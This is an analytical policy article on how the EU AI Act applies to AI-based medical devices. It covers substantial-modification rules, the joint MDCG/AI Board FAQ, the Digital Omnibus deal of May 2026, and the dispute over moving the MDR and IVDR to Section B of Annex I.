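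Reports from the notified bodies support Team-NB's emphasis on administration. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a manager at the notified body TÜV SÜD told a conference that the organisation was training staff and preparing its processes while waiting for member states to name the responsible authorities. By October 2025, Team-NB was warning that a shortage of reviewers could "massively hinder" the AI Act (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*).

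The Commission's Omnibus proposal would let a notified body submit one application and undergo one assessment for designation under both the AI Act and device law. MedTech Europe supported this in March 2026 but noted that separate legal acts would still govern the designations, so it also proposed moving devices to Section B of Annex I.

The final Omnibus combines the two routes that Team-NB had described. Device notified bodies can start under their existing designation, which eases the immediate shortage, but they must also apply for designation under the AI Act.

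### Updating the algorithm

A year after launch, the manufacturer wants to retrain the nodule software on new scans so that it finds smaller nodules. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system has reached the market or entered service that meets both of these conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
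- The change affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

Device law uses different terms. Whether the notified body must approve a change depends on whether the change is "significant" or "substantial" under the MDR or IVDR and related guidance. MedTech Europe has asked since March 2024 for the AI Act's concept to match the one in device law, so that routine updates do not lead to unnecessary assessments.

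The MDCG and the AI Board do not grant this in their answer to question 29. They call substantial modification an autonomous concept of the AI Act and refer to guidelines that the Commission must issue under Article 96. Once those exist, someone will still have to assess how they apply to devices.

Separate tests under the AI Act and device law could produce different results for the same update. If the manufacturer changes how the nodule software records its activity, the update could affect compliance with the AI Act's logging requirements without changing how well the software finds nodules. The update might be a substantial modification under the AI Act but not a significant change under device law. Adding detection of another disease would alter the intended purpose and probably require a new assessment under both laws.

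Under the May draft, bug fixes, security patches and usability improvements unrelated to safety were not substantial modifications. That sentence would have settled many of the simpler cases, but the final version leaves it out.

Question 30 is more useful to manufacturers. If the manufacturer specifies changes in advance and the notified body assesses them during the initial conformity assessment, those changes are not substantial modifications. The two bodies add that such changes should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR or IVDR either. For instance, the technical file for the nodule software could describe how the manufacturer will retrain the software, which performance limits it must stay within and how the manufacturer will check the result.

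It is less clear whether this covers software that changes only when its manufacturer releases a new version. The answer starts with systems that continue to learn after sale, as Article 43(4) does, but then refers to pre-determined changes more generally. The definition in Article 3(23) supports the broader reading, because it excludes any change the provider planned in the initial assessment. The two bodies expected future EU guidance to build on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that was then preparing guidance on plans for such changes.

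In August 2025, MedTech Europe suggested settling the remaining question in a revised FAQ. In March 2026, it argued for early guidance because companies might otherwise commit to designs and training data that are hard to change later. It also conceded that the MDR and IVDR do not define "significant change" and that the accepted framework comes from MDCG guidance. The association was therefore asking for alignment with guidance that is no more binding than the FAQ it had criticised on clinical studies.

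Team-NB had identified the same weakness, noting disputes over the meaning of "significant change" in device law. It suggested using the Commission's guidelines to clarify the terms in both laws together. This seems the better solution, since a revised FAQ could not override the Commission's interpretation of the AI Act.

### Answers overtaken by the Digital Omnibus

The MDCG and the AI Board do not appear to have revised the FAQ since June 2025, although they planned to keep it updated. Several of its answers no longer match the amended AI Act. OpenRegulatory's guide of 12 August 2026 still presents the FAQ as current and repeats its original date for the high-risk requirements.

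| Subject | FAQ of June 2025 | Amended AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk requirements for devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Devices already on sale (question 31) | Each unit sold from the start date must comply | Further units of the same type and model are exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| Real-world testing under Article 60 (question 25) | Provides for Annex III systems | Also provides for AI in products such as devices |
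| Template for monitoring plans (question 34) | Due by 2 February 2026 | Due by 2 September 2027 |

The change for devices already on sale matters most to manufacturers. In question 31, the two bodies followed the EU's general guide to product law, which applies "placing on the market" to each individual product. A copy of the nodule software sold to a new hospital after the start date would therefore have had to meet the AI Act's requirements, even if other hospitals had used the same version for years. The amended Act exempts types and models already on sale, so the new copy would not have to meet them.

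## Guidelines on high-risk classification and the proposal to rely on device law

Almost all medical AI is high-risk under Article 6(1), and the Commission's draft guidelines do not change that. MedTech Europe has put more effort into changing what high-risk classification entails, by asking legislators to move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I. It lost this argument in May 2026, but the revision of device law has kept the question open.

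### The Commission's draft

Article 6(5) of the AI Act required the Commission to publish classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of high-risk and non-high-risk systems. The Commission collected examples and questions in a consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025, but missed the deadline. It published a draft on 19 May 2026 and opened a second consultation. This probably closed on 23 July, since Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), suggested on 18 June that companies respond by that date. Some accounts say it closed on 23 June. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final text.

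For medical devices, the Commission restates the two conditions of Article 6(1), gives no full list of high-risk products and leaves open whether guidance for the sector will follow. In March 2026, MedTech Europe had asked for guidance written with expert groups such as the MDCG, so that companies would not have to wait for court rulings.

Under some EU product laws, manufacturers, including makers of toys and machinery, can sometimes skip an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. The draft makes clear that AI in such a product is high-risk even if the manufacturer takes this option, because classification depends on how much scrutiny the law requires for the product.

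This rule has little effect on devices, because the MDR and IVDR require a notified body for most products that contain AI. Osborne Clarke suggests that makers of class I software also cannot use self-certification to escape high-risk status, but this is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1). Ordinary class I software needs no third-party assessment, so it does not meet the second condition for high-risk status. The MDR also has no standards-based exemption from third-party assessment that the new rule could remove.

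The revision of device law could matter more. The firm points out that the Commission has also proposed changes to the classification rules for medical software, which could affect which programs need a notified body and therefore which are high-risk.

### Devices that also fall under Annex III

The draft also covers devices that appear in Annex III, the AI Act's list of sensitive uses. One entry includes systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients. The Commission gives the example of a system that ranks patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically. Osborne Clarke thinks a chatbot that judges how urgently someone in a mental health crisis needs help could also qualify. Appointment software, patient identification systems and tools that transcribe emergency calls do not qualify.

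If the supplier of the emergency department system added a module that gives clinical guidance on individual patients, the system would probably also be a medical device. If it needed assessment by a notified body, it would be high-risk under both Article 6(1) and Annex III, and under the draft the two routes apply at the same time. The supplier would have to satisfy the MDR and the AI Act's high-risk rules, including registration.

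The joint FAQ is compatible with this, because its answer on triage software concerns only the assessment procedure, which remains the one in device law. The double classification may still affect the deadline, because the rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for AI in products. A supplier whose system falls under both could hardly rely on the later date.

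Devices that measure patients' bodies may also be high-risk under Annex III, which covers biometric categorisation, meaning sorting people by sensitive characteristics inferred from biometric data. The Commission gives the example of a system that records how patients walk, infers health data from this and sorts them into early or advanced stages of a disease. It also counts heart and brain recordings and eye tracking as biometric data. Osborne Clarke therefore advises developers of software that tracks Parkinson's disease or detects dementia to examine this entry carefully. Such a system remains high-risk even if a clinician reviews the results or it is used in a research study.

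The Commission also reads "intended purpose" broadly. It considers advertising and terms of service as well as instructions, and includes foreseeable uses the provider has not explicitly excluded. The MDR also takes advertising into account, but relies on the manufacturer's stated purpose. A company that wrote its intended purpose only for device law may need to add exclusions.

### "Safety component"

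In March 2026, MedTech Europe complained that the AI Act's term "safety component" matches no established concept in the MDR or IVDR. It feared inconsistent interpretations and fragmented decisions by notified bodies.

The two device laws indeed have no concept of a safety component, but this makes no difference for much medical AI. Stand-alone software, such as the lung nodule program, is itself the medical device, so nobody needs to ask whether it is a safety component of one.

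The term matters for AI inside a larger device. An MRI scanner, for example, might have three AI functions:

- The first limits the radio energy so that the patient's tissue does not overheat.
- The second sharpens the images so that scans take less time.
- The third predicts when a part will wear out, so that the hospital can order a new one.

The 2024 definition of a safety component used the vague term "safety function". The Digital Omnibus replaced that term with the purpose of preventing or reducing risks, and excluded AI that serves only convenience or efficiency. The overheating control is a safety component under both definitions, but the maintenance function probably falls outside the new one.

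The image function is harder to classify. It is meant to improve efficiency, but it could also blur out a small tumour, and the exclusion does not cover AI whose malfunction would endanger health. Many functions in medical devices affect diagnosis or treatment in this way, so the new definition will probably help device makers less than companies in other industries. MedTech Europe still mentioned it in June 2026 among the changes that narrow the high-risk scope.

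A manufacturer can find much of the answer in its ISO 14971 risk file, which should already record the functions that control a risk and what happens when a function fails. The Commission's final guidelines could largely meet MedTech Europe's request by pointing manufacturers to that file, without any change to the law.

### Why MedTech Europe wants Section B

Clearer definitions would not help most makers of medical software, because their products are high-risk anyway under Rule 11. Guidelines cannot override that rule, but legislators can change what high-risk status entails. Products under Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, can still be high-risk, but the AI Act's requirements apply to them only through their own sector's law.

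In March 2026, MedTech Europe asked for the move to Section B, mainly to spare notified bodies a second designation. The move would also remove several problems the joint FAQ left open. For example, manufacturers would no longer have to judge the same update under both "substantial modification" and "significant change", and device law alone would govern clinical studies.

The Commission had already proposed the move on 16 December 2025, as part of a wider revision of the MDR and IVDR. The revision followed an evaluation that, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of the European Parliament's research service, found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The timing was odd because the Commission had kept devices in Section A in the Digital Omnibus, which it had presented four weeks earlier.

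### The deal of May 2026

Parliament and the Council thus faced the same question in two legislative procedures, and they dealt with the Omnibus first. In March 2026, Parliament took the position that sector laws should contain the AI requirements for products. MedTech Europe's digital health director welcomed this the following month (Olbrechts, 2026, in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*). The Council wanted devices to stay under both laws.

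MedTech Europe, COCIR (which represents makers of medical imaging equipment and health software) and DIGITALEUROPE (which represents the digital industry) jointly lobbied Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the member states' ambassadors to the EU. Negotiations on 28 April ended without agreement. In the early hours of 7 May, negotiators reached a deal that followed the Council's position on devices.

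In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe acknowledged the same day that this was not the outcome it had sought. It noted that industrial AI was exempted after sustained pressure from Germany, while medical devices were not. The Commission's new power to limit overlapping requirements could still ease the burden on device makers. MedTech Europe now called the revision of the MDR and IVDR "the critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns.

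### Would devices stay subject to the AI Act's requirements?

In its March 2026 paper, MedTech Europe assured the Commission that devices in Section B would "still remain fully subject to the AI Act's requirements", which would apply through device law. The AI Act does not guarantee this. Under Article 2(2) of the 2024 text, high-risk AI in Section B products is subject only to Article 6(1) on classification, Articles 102 to 109, which amend sector laws, and Article 112 on reviews of the Act. Article 57 on regulatory sandboxes also applies, but only to the extent that the sector's law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. The rules on data, logging and human oversight therefore have no effect on these products until that law incorporates them.

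The Commission's proposal would leave this to delegated acts, which Parliament and the Council can block but not amend. According to the text reproduced by the German Medical Association (2026), the Commission could use these acts to amend the general safety and performance requirements that devices must meet, which are listed in Annex I of the MDR. When it adopts such an act for high-risk AI devices, it "shall take into account" the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These provisions neither oblige the Commission to adopt an act nor set a deadline for one.

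The AI Act uses much the same phrase in its amendments to the laws on vehicles and aircraft, so the Commission did not invent weaker wording for devices. But the phrase allows the Commission to omit requirements as well as adapt them.

MedTech Europe evidently saw part of the problem, because in May 2026 it proposed an amendment that would require the Commission to adopt a delegated act within 12 months of the revised law's entry into force (MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision*, 2026). It said the move "does not amount to deregulation" because device law would come to contain the same safeguards.

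The amendment would make that more likely, but it covers only the "relevant" requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which concern the AI system itself. It does not cover the duties that Article 26, in another section, places on deployers such as hospitals.

| | Section A (current law) | Commission's proposal | MedTech Europe's amendment | German Medical Association's fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
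| Requirements for the AI system | Apply directly | Commission takes them into account if it acts | Commission must reflect the relevant ones | Device law must include them |
| Duties of deployers | Apply directly | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Device law must include them |
| Timing | From August 2028 | No deadline | Within 12 months of entry into force | Devices leave Section A only once the new rules apply |

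Under Section A, the manufacturer of the lung nodule software must design it so that a radiologist can disregard or override its findings, and the hospital must assign competent people to oversee it. MedTech Europe's amendment would probably move the manufacturer's duty into device law. It would not move the hospital's duty, because the general safety and performance requirements apply to devices and their manufacturers. The instructions could still tell the hospital to have a radiologist read every scan, but the AI Act would no longer oblige the hospital to organise this. MedTech Europe's claim of March 2026 is therefore wrong for deployers, and whether it holds for manufacturers depends on what the Commission later adopts.

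MedTech Europe also points to the EU Aviation Safety Agency, which builds AI requirements into its existing safety rules. The association calls this approach successful but gives no results. The comparison has limits, because the agency both drafts technical rules and certifies aircraft designs, while device law relies on many separate notified bodies that can only check products against existing requirements.

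### The critics' case

CPME, which represents European doctors, and HOPE, which represents hospitals and healthcare services, opposed the move even before the Omnibus deal. On 10 March 2026, they asked legislators in their *Open letter to safeguard safe, transparent, and accountable AI for Medical Devices* (2026) to keep devices under the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

On 15 July they published a second letter, CPME's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), with four other organisations: the consumer groups BEUC and ANEC, the hospital pharmacists' association EAHP and the digital rights group CDT Europe. The six asked legislators to drop the proposed move and made three main arguments.

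They first argued that the move would remove protections rather than duplication. They listed safeguards that would no longer apply, including checks of training data for bias, measures against automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) and the protection of fundamental rights. They said that later Commission acts could not replace these safeguards, because device law has no basis for deployers' duties or fundamental rights, and that relying on such acts would weaken other requirements.

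The letter's argument is convincing on deployers and fundamental rights but less so on safety, where its claim that patients would be "left unprotected" is overstated. The MDR would still require risk management, clinical evidence and cybersecurity, and manufacturers would still have to address any bias that endangers patients' health.

The six organisations also said that the AI Act already avoids most duplication. They cited the single technical file and declaration of conformity, shared incident reporting and, since the Omnibus, the single application for notified bodies. MedTech Europe has no good answer to this. In its May 2026 paper, it presented a single conformity assessment and reporting to the usual device authorities as benefits of the move, but the AI Act already provides for both.

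The AI Act does not remove the difference in definitions or the need for notified bodies to obtain a second designation. The critics would handle such problems through guidance. They cite the joint FAQ as proof that coordination works, but it left the question of software updates unanswered.

Their last argument was that legislators had only just decided to keep devices under the AI Act, and that reopening the question would create new uncertainty. That is a fair concern for companies planning for 2028. However, the Commission had made its proposal about five months before the deal, and legislators still had to address it.

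The German Medical Association took a more flexible position on 9 July 2026. It supports the general aims of the revision and would prefer to drop the proposed move, but would accept it if device law included the AI Act's requirements in full. Its main concern is human oversight, because doctors are responsible for the whole process of diagnosis and treatment and must be able to oversee an AI system's recommendations and reject them. The association considers this too important to leave to delegated acts and wants it in the regulation. It would also change the wording "take into account" to "include".

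It also warned of a gap in which the AI Act no longer applied to devices and the new rules did not yet exist. The high-risk requirements start only in August 2028, so this gap would open if devices had left Section A by then but the Commission had not finished its delegated act. Even under MedTech Europe's 12-month deadline, the revised law would have to enter into force by August 2027 to be sure of avoiding the gap, and manufacturers would need extra time to adapt. If the revision came late, companies would first have to comply with the AI Act directly and then switch to device law.

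Another critic is TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. In September 2026, as EU health ministers met, its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned against a "sector exit" of medical devices from the AI Act under cover of the device reform. The association has a commercial interest in independent testing, and some of its members run notified bodies. But the move to Section B would not by itself end the notified bodies' role, since they would still assess devices under the MDR and IVDR.

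### The revision in late 2026

DIGITALEUROPE (2026) also backed the Commission's proposal in a June position paper. In October, six organisations called on Parliament and the Council to create a single regulatory pathway for medical AI, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Dispositivi medici con AI. Sei organizzazioni europee chiedono un unico percorso regolatorio* (2026). The signatories were MedTech Europe, COCIR, DIGITALEUROPE, the pharmaceutical industry associations EFPIA and EUCOPE, and ESTRO, a society of radiotherapy professionals. ESTRO's support suggests that not all clinicians share the view of CPME and the German Medical Association.

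Parliament's own committees may disagree too. By July, the internal market and consumer protection committee had a draft opinion rejecting the move, which the open letter welcomed. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that the health committee adopted its position on the revision in a vote on 3 December 2026.

TÜV-Verband said the same day that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety, and warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its reaction suggests that the committee kept some form of the move, but doesn't show whether it added a deadline or duties for deployers. Parliament and the Council must still agree on the revised law, and in May the Council insisted on keeping devices under both sets of rules. Until they agree, the MDR and IVDR remain in Section A, and manufacturers have to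 prepare for the AI Act's requirements in August 2028.
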